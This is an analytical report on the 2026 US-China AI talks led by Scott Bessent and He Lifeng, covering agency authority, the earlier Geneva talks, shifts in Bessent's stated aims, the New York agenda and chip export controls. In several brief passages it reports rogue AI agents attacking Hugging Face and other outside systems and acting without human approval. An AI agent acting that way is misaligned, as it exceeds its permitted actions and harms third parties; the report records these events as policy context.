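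The analysts overstate their case when they describe the government's power over the release of frontier models as almost non-existent, because they also report the export-control order against Anthropic, which led the company to take a product off the market. Commerce, at least, had both expertise and legal power, but it lacked a settled procedure connecting them. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and lawmakers wrote export controls to govern sales abroad, so the controls are an imprecise way of deciding whether a model is safe.

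Bessent had more authority than technical expertise. He could obtain a decision from the president, already had a diplomatic channel, and understood the economic interests involved. Since June he had also had a role in the national-security review. He depended on other agencies for technical evaluation.

Suppose the two governments wanted to agree on when a model is dangerous enough to warn each other about. CAISI would have to explain how to measure the danger, and the NSA would have to say how much of its classified test it was willing to reveal. If the danger was that the model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, the experts would come from the Department of Energy, whose nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for that risk in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Commerce would want to know whether sharing the method broke its export rules. The Treasury would have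 to bring all of them to a common position before Bessent could put anything to He Lifeng, and the Asia Society thinks his staff is too small for that coordination.

The June order only partly helps with this. It gives the Treasury a formal link to the NSA and CISA, but it focuses on cyberattacks and does not name the Department of Energy. The Asia Society thinks nuclear, biological and chemical risks may be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange, because neither government wants such knowledge to spread. For those talks, Bessent would need experts from outside the arrangement he helps lead.

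He Lifeng was in much the same position, as he did not control China's main AI institutions. Both men could approve a process, but neither could carry out its technical part with his own staff.

### Why the Geneva talks of May 2024 stalled

The only earlier official talks on AI, held in Geneva, are the obvious test of this argument, but analysts disagree about what went wrong there. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. China's team came from the foreign ministry's North America and Oceania department, not its arms-control department.

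MacCarthy and Schonander describe the meeting as a mismatch in which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted from the risks of AI to political and trade complaints. On this reading, the problem was China's choice of delegates, not the American one. Rush Doshi's complaint about the Chinese delegation, which The Decoder reported, fits this account.

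The Asia Society is more critical of the American side. It says that generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council staffed the channel, and that neither government sent an institution with both technical capacity and authority over frontier models. The two accounts differ mainly over what counts as a technical expert. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy, which made them more technical than their Chinese counterparts, but they did not run a laboratory that tests models.

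The Asia Society says that the channel did not survive the change of president in January 2025, mainly because of how the two sides had staffed it. The end of the talks is weak evidence for that explanation, since a new administration with different priorities might have closed even a well-staffed channel. The eight months between the Geneva meeting and the end of Biden's term are more informative. No second round took place in that time, although Biden and Xi did reach their agreement on nuclear weapons in November 2024, which required no expertise in testing models. This suggests that leaders can produce a statement of principle without much technical work, but that regular cooperation needs people who can continue the work between summits.

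Appointing Bessent and He Lifeng corrected one fault of the Geneva talks, because both were senior and had their presidents' backing. It did not address the other, the lack of people who evaluate models. If the Brookings account is right, it could have made that problem worse on the American side by replacing technology specialists with a finance minister.

### The case for and against a Treasury lead

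The best argument for Bessent is that he could commit the government. Several agencies were competing for control of frontier AI, and the restrictions on Fable in June showed how quickly American policy could change. A Chinese negotiator who asked what rules applied to American models might have received different answers from Commerce, the NSA and the White House science office. Bessent was in a better position than most officials at those agencies to take such a disagreement to Trump.

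The companies also trusted him, which mattered more than in most negotiations because testing in the United States is voluntary and the government can promise China little without their cooperation. According to one of Chen's sources, Washington had floated the idea that American and Chinese AI laboratories should "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. An official whom the companies distrusted would have struggled to persuade them to accept this. Bessent had also spent the spring on the risk of such attacks, though from the banks' point of view.

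Critics can reply that understanding why banks fear a model does not mean Bessent knows how to judge one. His access to the president does not provide the Treasury with evaluators. This weakness would show as soon as the talks became specific. In July Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy who has also written for the Asia Society, told Chen that the first meeting would probably try to settle basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model. Under the June order, the director of the NSA, rather than Bessent, makes that decision for the American government. In September the administration had still not published its criteria, so Bessent had no public definition to offer.

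China reportedly preferred technical talks to political ones, which also counts against choosing Bessent. Talks between a Treasury secretary and a vice premier are political, however well the two know each other. China nevertheless sent He Lifeng, so either its preference was weak or it expected specialists to do the technical work at other meetings.

Bessent's defenders can reasonably answer most of these criticisms. A lead negotiator does not have to be the expert, and the American team at the London trade talks, which covered export controls, had included the commerce secretary. None of the other candidates could have covered the whole subject either. Lutnick oversaw the testers but would have brought export controls into the talks, and Kratsios had a Chinese counterpart but little record on safety.

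The case for a Treasury lead depends on experts from CAISI and the NSA taking part. With their support, the delegation would be stronger than the one in Geneva because it would have more authority and at least as much expertise. If they were absent, it would repeat the American half of the problem that the Asia Society saw in Geneva, only with a higher-ranking lead.

### Whether technical experts went to New York

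MacCarthy and Schonander had proposed this combination in July, with each country sending both senior officials who could speak for their government and qualified technical experts from the main agencies. The experts would then stay in regular contact and exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks. MacCarthy and Schonander were worried by a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, because his presence would have made the first meeting more political. They advised Washington to send officials of similar political weight to China's, and to bring technical experts whatever China did.

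The 20 September meeting clearly satisfied the first half of the proposal. Cai did not lead the Chinese side, but He Lifeng and Bessent were both senior enough.

There is little evidence about whether technology or security officials took part in the talks, but the agency reports name only the three principals, which suggests that no such officials did. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's account, describes the day as consultations on economic and trade issues and mentions AI only in its last sentence. Sedensky's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) mentions no technology official alongside Bessent and Greer at their press briefing, even though Bessent's main announcement was an AI proposal.

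These omissions are much better evidence about senior officials than about their staff. Reports of the London trade talks named other ministers and negotiators besides the two leaders, so reporters would probably have mentioned Kratsios, Lutnick or Yin Hejun if they had attended in New York. But news reports seldom list advisers, and CAISI or NSA specialists could have been in the building or joined the lower-level meetings tentatively scheduled for the Monday. The Asia Society had suggested watching for Zeng Yi, a widely respected Chinese AI safety researcher, as a sign of how seriously Beijing took the technical side, but neither Xinhua nor Sedensky mentions him.

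Economic officials could handle the first American proposal, under which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents that might affect national security. Ministers can agree to such a system in principle and leave specialists to define an incident later. The plans Bessent described in November are more demanding. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), they include exchanging practices for testing advanced models before release. For that, he would need staff from CAISI, the NSA or the Department of Energy.

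## What Bessent said the talks were for

When Bessent first explained the AI talks, in a television interview in May, he said he wanted to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. He did not mention testing models before their release. By November he was speaking of risks the two countries shared and misunderstandings between them.

### A protocol against non-state actors

Bessent gave the interview to CNBC in Beijing on 14 May, during the summit. Most of it was about trade, Iran and inflation. The AI talks came up only when the presenter, Joe Kernen, asked how the United States should handle models such as Mythos, which hackers could use. According to CNBC's transcript (2026), Bessent replied that "the two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol of best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

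Non-state actors are criminals, terrorists and other groups that do not act for a government. Anthropic had announced Mythos five weeks earlier, and The Daily Signal reports that officials feared such groups would use it to disrupt markets and the global financial system, which is a Treasury concern. The subject was also easy for two rivals to discuss, because neither government wants these groups breaking into its banks and they can talk about that danger without discussing their own armed forces or spies.

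Bessent committed himself to a protocol, which suggests something written, but he did not say what it would require of either side or how non-state actors might get hold of a model. They could steal its trained parameters from the company's servers, buy access under a false name, or download it if it is an open-weight model. Better security would help prevent theft, and customer checks would help catch false names. Only limits on what developers publish would stop the downloads, and those would be much harder for either government to agree to.

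Bessent said the government did not want to "stifle innovation" and that everything the AI companies had done with Washington so far had been voluntary.

Bessent also wanted the United States to put its own best practices and "U.S. values" into the arrangement and "then roll those out to the world". He returned to standards on 23 June in a speech to the Economic Club of New York, published by the Treasury as *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent at The Economic Club*. One of his five principles was that "America will write the rules of the next economy", because "standards can become strategy". His examples were stablecoins and payment systems, and he mentioned AI only in a list of industries in which America must lead. Still, the principle fits what he had said in Beijing. Although China would help draw up the first rules for AI, its rules were the ones Bessent least wanted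 the world to adopt.

### Warnings about losing the race

The prepared text of the June speech does not mention the talks with China, but Bessent discussed them at the same event, and his remarks there affect how the May interview should be read. *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," and reports that he ranked this above worries about safety or lost jobs. If he meant it literally, an agreement that made the United States lose its lead would be a bad one, even if it stopped many terrorists.

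Bessent kept up the warnings until the week of the New York meeting. SiliconANGLE published *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) on 21 July, the day Chen reported that he would lead the September talks. On 8 September he said at an event hosted by Breitbart, a conservative news site, that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him as saying there would be "no day after tomorrow". Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, took the remark as a sign of anxiety in Washington that Beijing might be catching up.

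On 15 September Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms were using distillation to copy closed American models. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that he called for more American open-source models in response. In this debate, "open-source" usually means that anyone can download a model's parameters.

That advice is hard to reconcile with the purpose he had given in May. More American open models would give non-state actors access to more models, and nobody can recall a model once people, possibly including criminals, have downloaded it. Bessent could answer that companies should publish only the less dangerous models, or test them thoroughly first. But either policy would require a rule for deciding which models are too dangerous to publish, and he did not offer one.

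### "Shared risks" and "bifurcation"

The next day, four days before the New York meeting, Bessent gave Axios a three-sentence written statement. He first mentioned the American lead in AI, then said the United States was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". He expected the discussions to cover "both open and closed weight models".

Being open to discussions is a smaller commitment than setting up a protocol, and the statement did not mention non-state actors. The statement's last sentence was the most specific. The maker of a closed model can watch how customers use it, refuse some of them and withdraw the model, but the maker of an open-weight model can do none of this after release. Many of China's leading models are open-weight, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Talks about only closed models would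 have left out much of the Chinese industry, and talks about only open models would have left out the most capable American systems.

"Shared risks" is broader than the danger Bessent described in May. One likely reason, though Bessent did not give it, is the attack on Hugging Face, which had become public about two weeks earlier. AI agents built on an American company's models carried out the attack, so a protocol against terrorists and criminals would not have prevented it.

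"Bifurcation" means splitting in two, and Bessent did not say what he thought might split. The most familiar meaning in economic policy is a division of the world's technology into American and Chinese halves, each with its own chips, models and technical standards. That reading fits his later assurance that the United States wanted "to de-risk, not to decouple". It fits less well with threatening sanctions on Chinese AI companies, or with American export controls, which already push the two industries apart.

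He may instead have been thinking of safety rules. If each government tests for different dangers, a company in one country can release a model that the other government would have held back. To avoid this, the two governments would have to compare their tests, which Bessent proposed in November.

A third possibility is that "systems" meant the two countries' forms of government and economy. Bessent had used the word that way in June, when he warned against letting "authoritarian or mercantilist systems" write the world's standards. The two systems are already different, so the aim would be to keep the countries from losing touch or misreading each other.

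Each meaning calls for different negotiations. Bessent would have to discuss chips and market access to keep the technology from dividing. Comparing tests requires people who know how to test models, and preventing misreadings mainly requires regular contact. In November he spoke of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is closest to the third meaning. He may have meant that all along, or he may have replaced an ambitious aim with an easier one.

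### From transparency to testing

After the New York session on 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the United States wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". The Associated Press also quotes him as saying it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the top two AI powers, "just like any cross-border activity".

The comparison comes naturally to a finance minister, whose officials routinely exchange information with foreign counterparts about banks and payments. It also changed what he was asking of the United States, which in May was going to supply the best practices and values. Transparency between two powers requires the Americans to disclose information too. The only disclosure he proposed that day was notifying each other of AI incidents, and he did not name the goals or threats he thought the two countries shared.

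Bessent gave his fullest account of the talks' purpose on 10 November, at a New York gala for the 60th anniversary of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said that the United States had begun the dialogue at Trump's direction, to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding. Besides a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in Lawder and Freifeld's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

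This is more concrete than anything he had said before, but it requires little of either government. Exchanging practices means each side explains how it tests models. Neither has to adopt the other's tests or hold back a model that fails its own.

"Human judgment" is less clear. It could refer to weapons, as in the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear decisions, or equally to AI agents that act without anyone's approval, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did. Bessent applied it to the whole technology, so he committed the United States to a principle without saying which decisions a human must make.

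Bessent said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide. He also expected the agenda to grow, since advances in AI would create a need for "new areas of risk management". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* notes that the plans included no commitment to slow AI development.

In May, Bessent described the danger as coming from groups that neither government controlled. By November, he described it as coming from the models that American and Chinese companies were building, and from how each government might react to the other country's models. Terrorists and criminals may still be among the "common threats", but he no longer presented them as the reason for talking.

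Some of this change may reflect his audiences rather than his policy. In May he was answering a question about hackers. In November he was speaking to people who had spent their careers promoting contact with China, with the Chinese ambassador in the room. AI was only one part of that speech, which covered the whole relationship, and Sedensky reported it as a speech on trade without mentioning AI. The offer to exchange testing practices is better evidence of a real change than the wording, because Bessent put it in a prepared text eight days before the two presidents were due in Shenzhen, where they could take it up.

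### "Because we are in the lead"

Bessent based his confidence about the talks on the claim that America's lead in AI had made them possible. He told CNBC that the United States could have full discussions with China "because we are in the lead", and he doubted that the same discussions would be taking place if China were as far ahead. In June, Seth reports, he said the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead".

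He did not spell out his reasoning, but it is easy enough to reconstruct. A country that is behind has reason to fear models it cannot yet build or defend against, and it can learn from the leader's experience with them. The leader can therefore ask for something in return and write the first draft of any rules. If the leader slows down, the other side can get what it wants by catching up instead of negotiating.

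Bessent was reasoning in terms of leverage, as he had earlier in the same interview. When Kernen asked which country was in the stronger position on trade, Bessent answered that economic history favoured the country with the deficit because it was the customer.

There is some evidence for his view of China's motives. Semafor cites a New York Times report that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, so at least one Chinese institution wanted an American model it could not otherwise get. But wanting access to a model is different from wanting a safety agreement, and no Chinese official has said that China joined the talks because it was behind.

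American diplomats have long argued, as Bessent did, for negotiating from strength. Dean Acheson, secretary of state under Harry Truman, wanted to build "situations of strength" before dealing with the Soviet Union, and admirers of Ronald Reagan credit his military build-up with bringing about the 1987 treaty that abolished a class of missiles. The first agreement limiting American and Soviet strategic missiles fits the argument less well. It came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers, and Washington wanted a limit partly because the Soviets had caught up.

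The history of AI talks also suggests that an American lead is not enough to keep China negotiating. American companies were already ahead in May 2024, when the Biden administration's talks in Geneva led to no second round. A lead may have helped bring China back in 2026, but something else must have changed too. Two possibilities are the arrival of models like Mythos and Trump and Xi's plan to meet several times in one year.

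None of the three senators Semafor questioned after the Beijing summit made Bessent's argument, even when they liked the talks. Two of them gave reasons that would hold just as well if China were level with the United States. James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, supported the administration's approach because the two countries were "the two innovators" and needed some agreed parameters. He expected AI to threaten Chinese culture just as it would threaten America's. Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey and former State Department officer, thought the two most powerful countries always needed some baseline relationship. He was not opposed to the talks but wanted details.

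Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, opposed the idea. He thought the two countries were "more competing than cooperating", doubted that China was a trustworthy partner, and thought talks would likely involve the theft of intellectual property. If the talks helped China catch up, they would eliminate the US lead that Bessent argued would make them work.

How serious this danger is depends on what the two sides exchange. A detailed description of how to test a model for hacking skills can reveal which abilities American developers have found in their models, how they drew them out, and where the safeguards fail, while a general description reveals little. Bessent's testimony about distillation supports Blumenthal on trust, but it also weakens the case against talking, since Chinese companies were using the outputs of American models to copy them without any help from a government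 dialogue. Talks limited to incidents and general methods would add little to what China can already learn, but a joint examination of particular models could add a great deal. Bessent's phrase "best practices" does not make clear which he had in mind.

Another weakness of the argument is that if China talks only because it is behind, it will have less reason to talk as it catches up. It might even put off firm commitments until it can bargain from a better position. In May Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind us". By September he was warning of what would happen if they pulled away, though on 16 September he still said that the United States was the leader. An agreement would last longer if it rested on a danger that both governments would still face once China had caught up, and Bessent moved towards that kind of reason when he began to speak of shared risks.

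### Whether his aims fitted Trump's position

Trump had refused to slow AI development, arguing that this would help China catch up. Axios reports that the administration flatly rejected leading AI companies' calls for a slower pace. Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system Bessent had proposed when they met at the White House in September, but Lawder and Freifeld write that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

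Bessent and Trump agreed on the speed of AI development. None of Bessent's statements from May to November proposed a slowdown, and he shared Trump's premise that the American lead mattered more than anything else in AI policy. The two countries could warn each other of incidents and compare tests without delaying any models.

Bessent and Trump were further apart on guardrails, at least in their language. Bessent told CNBC in May that the Americans would be "discussing the A.I. guardrails with the Chinese". In the autumn, after Trump had shown his reluctance, Bessent spoke of best practices, a direct channel and risk management. This language was closer to what the president would accept, but outsiders cannot tell whether Bessent softened it because of Trump.

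A conflict would arise if a test found something dangerous. Testing a model before release gives the developer a chance to fix it or withhold it, and both take time. A government that asks for a delay slows at least some development, but if it can never ask, the test only records a danger that the public is about to face. American testing was voluntary under the June executive order, so companies could decide on a delay themselves and spare Trump from having to. Bessent has not said what either government should do if a company releases the model despite the danger.

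Trump's argument also leaves more room for negotiation than his refusal suggests. He objected that China would catch up if the United States slowed down. That is a good reason not to slow down alone but a much weaker one not to slow down together, because the gap could stay the same if both countries slowed equally and each could check on the other. Bessent was the official best placed to explore this with China, and his call for more transparency would have been a first step towards the necessary checks. But he did not present it that way, and an administration that wanted to win the race had little reason to ask him to.

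So Bessent's aims were consistent with Trump's position as long as they were limited to information and the dialogue didn't produce rules about when a company may release a model.

### What China said it wanted

China had not asked for a slowdown either. In mid-September its foreign ministry objected to the American companies' calls for one and warned against "fear-mongering", according to Axios. It called instead for the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared losing a lead, while the Chinese ministry spoke of spreading the technology's benefits.

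The ministry had set out its purpose for the dialogue in May, when its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States, as "two leading AI powers", should work together to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI". Seth quotes him as adding that AI should then contribute to human progress and the "common welfare of the international community".

Guo put development before governance and named no particular danger. He also described the two countries as equals, whereas Bessent described a leader and a follower. "Open and inclusive" may be partly a complaint about American export controls, although the ministry did not mention them in that sentence. Bessent wanted to spread American values around the world and Guo spoke for the world's common welfare, so each government was in effect claiming to act for countries that were not at the talks.

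The two sides still differed in tone in November. At the New York gala, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, used Bessent's word "reciprocity" but told the guests that the two countries "stand to gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation", as Sedensky reports. Covering Bessent's speech for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, Shi and Liu (2026) wrote in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* that the new dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but they left out his points about testing before release and human judgment, and his warning against illusions.

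## How the trade agenda and the AI agenda met in New York

Bessent and He Lifeng had one day in New York to discuss the economic disputes left over from the Busan truce and a newer list of questions about AI. Officials and news agencies had described the economic agenda in the days before. The AI list comes mainly from one anonymous source, whom Chen quoted on 4 September, when the plan was still to hold a separate meeting on AI. The list is good evidence of what Washington wanted to discuss that month, but weaker evidence of what Bessent said to He on the 20th.

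### What was on the table

| Item | Who wanted it | US authority | Raised on 20 September? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the trade truce | Both | Trade Representative (tariffs); Commerce (suspended export rule) | Expected; not confirmed |
| Rare earths | United States | None over China's export licences | Expected; not confirmed |
| Farm purchases | United States | Trade Representative, with Agriculture | Expected; not confirmed |
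| Board of Trade | Both | Trade Representative | Yes |
| Monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks | United States | CISA and NSA; Treasury's clearinghouse | Partly, through the proposed incident notices |
| Laboratories that "police themselves" and share threat information | United States | No power to compel; Commerce and Treasury have voluntary schemes | Unknown |
| Distillation of US models | United States | Commerce (export controls); Treasury (sanctions) | Unknown |
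| A Chinese model as capable as Mythos | United States | CAISI and NSA can assess it; nobody can restrict it | Unknown |

Once the truce lapsed on 10 November, both governments would be free to raise tariffs again.

Washington complained that China had not kept earlier promises on rare earths and farm goods. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* quotes a senior American official who said two days before the meeting that China's supply of critical minerals had "not been up to par". Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that China alone had blocked any mention of "critical minerals" in a joint statement by the G20 finance ministers, and that its soybean buying had picked up only in late summer. The News International's *US, China to discuss AI, trade, and rare earths* (2026) also listed the farm commitments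 among the day's subjects. The Straits Times expected the Americans to press China over Iran too, since China buys much of Iran's oil. Iran was one of the few subjects on which Bessent's own department had clear authority, because the Treasury administers sanctions.

The Board of Trade produced the most definite economic result. Greer's office had asked for public comments on it in June, and Bessent had suggested that each country might cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. On 9 September, Harding doubted that the board would be fully working before the summit. Eleven days later, Bessent and Greer announced that the two sides had agreed to put it into operation. "Today those notions have become reality," Greer told reporters, according to Sedensky, but the negotiators were still discussing which goods would qualify, with consumer goods, farm products, energy and medical devices among the possibilities.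 In November, administration officials said there would be no Board of Trade agreements to announce on Trump's trip to Asia, so Harding's caution was reasonable. The two countries had set up a procedure but had not yet cut any tariffs.

Rogue AI agents had attacked outside computer systems that summer, which made the AI items more urgent for both governments. If laboratories did "police themselves", one that saw someone using its model to probe a bank's network might warn the others, including those in the other country, so they could look for the same attacker. But a useful warning could also show a competitor how the attacker had got past the laboratory's safeguards.

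The other two American items, distillation and the prospect of a Chinese model that could match Mythos at cyberattacks, concerned only China. Chinese companies had already presented what they described as Mythos-like products. No American agency could stop the release of such a model, so the point of raising it would have been to learn what Beijing intended to do, especially if the developer planned to publish its weights.

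Nobody has said publicly whether Bessent raised all of this with He. Bessent did propose that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents, which overlaps with the monitoring of cyberattacks. Mueller reports that the two officials discussed a standing dialogue on AI.

### What Beijing wanted

China wanted the AI talks to produce a result for the summit, since a failure would have left Xi with less to show for his visit. That gave its negotiators a reason to accept a modest agreement quickly.

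Beijing reportedly preferred technical discussions, which could have taught Chinese specialists how Americans test advanced models. That knowledge would have been useful to them even if the talks produced no agreement. But the ministers met for only one day, with a mostly economic agenda, which left little time for technical discussion.

There is weaker evidence for the demand that limits bind both countries equally. Chen found it in a post criticising Anthropic on a blog affiliated with Chinese state media, not in a negotiator's statement. But it fits a complaint that Chinese officials seem to have made. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Chen that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States sufficiently regulated its most advanced models. In the days before Chen's report, China's internet regulator had publicly warned of "extreme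 AI loss of control risks". Beijing could point out that the agents behind the summer's best-known attack ran on an American company's models, and that American testing was voluntary.

Some American proposals would have fit equal limits better than others. Laboratories in both countries could police themselves, and both governments could report incidents. But in its complaints about distillation and a future Chinese Mythos, the United States sought restraint only from China.

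Before the May summit, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". The newsletter aisafetychina, which reported the remark, took it as a sign that Beijing was open to a broader agenda than keeping models from terrorists. Asia Times (2026) quotes Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, as saying that China's real concerns included access to technology and easier export controls, and that Washington would not compromise on either. Chen Xia expected "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". Chinese state media and commentators also argued that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, whereas Bessent claimed that China was talking because it was behind.

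### Craig Mundie as go-between

Chen's source called Craig Mundie, the former Microsoft executive who was sounding out Chinese counterparts, an important go-between. Mundie co-chairs a "Track II" dialogue, in which private experts talk without committing their governments. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes an informal network of such meetings at think tanks and universities.

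A private go-between lets a government learn which ideas the other side would reject before a minister proposes them. If Mundie was testing the proposal that laboratories police themselves, Bessent may have known roughly how He would respond. Chen does not say which proposals Mundie carried, whom he spoke to or who in Washington had asked him to carry them, and no official has confirmed his role. There is no evidence that Mundie attended the New York meeting. Chen says Microsoft had one of the deepest relationships with Beijing of any foreign technology company. That may help explain Mundie's access, though Chen does not make the connection.

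### The American and Chinese accounts

Bessent had given trade and AI equal weight when he spoke to reporters, and he and Greer gave a concrete result or proposal for each. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is far less specific. It covers AI only in its last sentence: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." The rest is about economic and trade matters, including how to implement what the two sides had agreed in previous rounds. It doesn't mention the Board of Trade or the proposed incident notices.

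*China Daily*, a state newspaper, ran the Xinhua text under a headline about AI, so its editors evidently thought the last sentence, on AI, was the most newsworthy. Reuters had summarised Chinese state media as listing AI among the economic and trade matters, but Xinhua's English text mentions AI in a separate sentence. The text is therefore weaker evidence that Beijing regarded AI as a trade issue than the Reuters summary suggests.

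The silence about incident notices could mean that China had not accepted the idea, or that it was saving the announcement for Xi. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Sedensky that the mechanism was an "initial outcome" of the meeting, but Bessent had said that evening only that the United States had proposed it.

China had also announced the trip as a trade visit. The ministry said He would lead a delegation from 19 to 23 September to discuss economic and trade issues of mutual concern, according to PTI's *US and China Negotiators Rush to Finalize Talks Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (2026).

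### How far the trade role shaped the agenda

The shared session and the choice of He are strong evidence that Bessent's trade role shaped the meeting. If Kratsios had led the US side, he would probably have met with China's science minister, and they would not have discussed soybeans.

The summit deadline is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. With four days left, the negotiators needed something the presidents could announce. A promise to notify each other of incidents was easier to announce than a settlement on distillation, which would require evidence about particular companies. The evidence is weaker because any other American lead would have faced the same deadline, though perhaps with fewer other results to prepare for it.

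Two weeks before Bessent compared AI with "any cross-border activity", Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, had suggested to Chen a channel through which the two countries could share observations and jointly monitor incidents. That suggestion was much the same as incident notices, so Bessent's comparison does not show that the idea came from finance.

Most of the AI items came from security concerns. Mythos appeared in April and raised the fear of a Chinese equivalent, and the Hugging Face attack strengthened the case for monitoring and incident notices. Beijing had pressed for the AI talks and had its own worries about American regulation. An official from the NSA or the White House science office would probably have brought a similar list.

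Distillation is the exception, because it resembles an old trade grievance. Trump's first-term tariffs on China began with an investigation into the taking of American technology and intellectual property, and a trade negotiator would readily raise a new version of that complaint with a Chinese vice premier. Even on this issue, it was Kratsios who had publicly accused Moonshot in June.

The list's omissions may also reflect Bessent's trade role. In July, Reuters had named armed forces and labour markets among the governments' concerns about AI, but neither appears among the proposals Chen reported in September. A lead negotiator from the State Department might have added weapons. Even if Bessent's background kept military AI off the list, the two presidents took up the subject themselves in November.

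On balance, the trade role accounts for the format and the company better than for the AI proposals.

### Why chips are the hard case

Advanced chips belong to both agendas because China has wanted to buy them and companies need their computing power to train frontier models. A negotiator responsible for trade and AI could offer chips in return for a safety promise, or drop a safety demand to protect a trade deal.

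The administration had already bargained with chip controls. In June 2025, days after the London talks, Bessent told senators that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025). A month later, as the United States prepared to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again, he called the control on it "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). The Hill's *Democrats blast Lutnick for reversal on China, semiconductors* reports that Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on rare-earth magnets.

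The Busan truce went further by suspending the rule on affiliates of restricted companies. Senators told Trump in a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2025) that earlier presidents had refused to negotiate away national security controls and that he had turned them into "a chip to bargain away". Lutnick did not really dispute that description when asked in April 2026 about restoring the rule. He called it "part of the balance of that full trade agreement", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*.

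In those cases Washington eased controls in exchange for minerals and a calmer trade relationship. When the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026 that AI talks were likely, specialists began to argue about whether Washington would next ease controls in exchange for cooperation on safety. The online magazine Domino Theory sets out their positions. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would close the gap in AI. He would pair narrow safety talks with tighter controls, so that the United States could write the rules it thought best and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic also wants tighter controls. It argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will spend less time testing their products, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.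 Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, by contrast, thinks Washington should consider loosening controls in exchange for a safety pact, because the controls are "an act of aggression" and have not prevented China from building powerful AI. Paul Triolo objects more narrowly to Anthropic's position. He says a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical safety talks harder.

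The United States cannot recall chips once it has shipped them, but either government can quietly break a promise about testing. That favours McGuire's position unless each side can check on the other. Harding likewise advises officials to be sceptical of guardrails that nobody can verify or enforce. Mallaby's exchange would make more sense if the United States shipped the chips in stages and stopped when China broke the agreement.

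Chips had been a subject at the Beijing summit. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the welcome banquet on 14 May. It quotes an American comment that the issue "did come up" and that "something could happen on that", and calls Washington's messages about chips inconsistent. Harding listed export controls among the possible AI topics for the September summit and urged Trump to reject any agreement that weakened them. Neither Bessent's remarks to reporters on 20 September nor Xinhua's account mentions chips.

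### "Commerce has the pen"

Bessent usually answered that licences were a matter for the Commerce Department. This is broadly right as a matter of law. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026), Lutnick said that Commerce and the State Department had worked out the terms for selling the H200. He did not mention the Treasury. The answer is also convenient for a negotiator, who can tell the other side that he has no authority to offer chips. He Lifeng had reason to doubt it, because the H20 and the affiliates rule had both been part of his dealings with Bessent.

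In November Bessent reportedly criticised Lutnick over Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that buys Nvidia chips and is accused of illegally diverting them to China. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, report that on the Thursday after the midterm elections Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, Commerce's list of companies that raise national security concerns. Lutnick reportedly said he would look into it. Their sources say Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts to act against the company because he feared escalating the trade war. A Commerce spokesperson said no such conversation had taken place.

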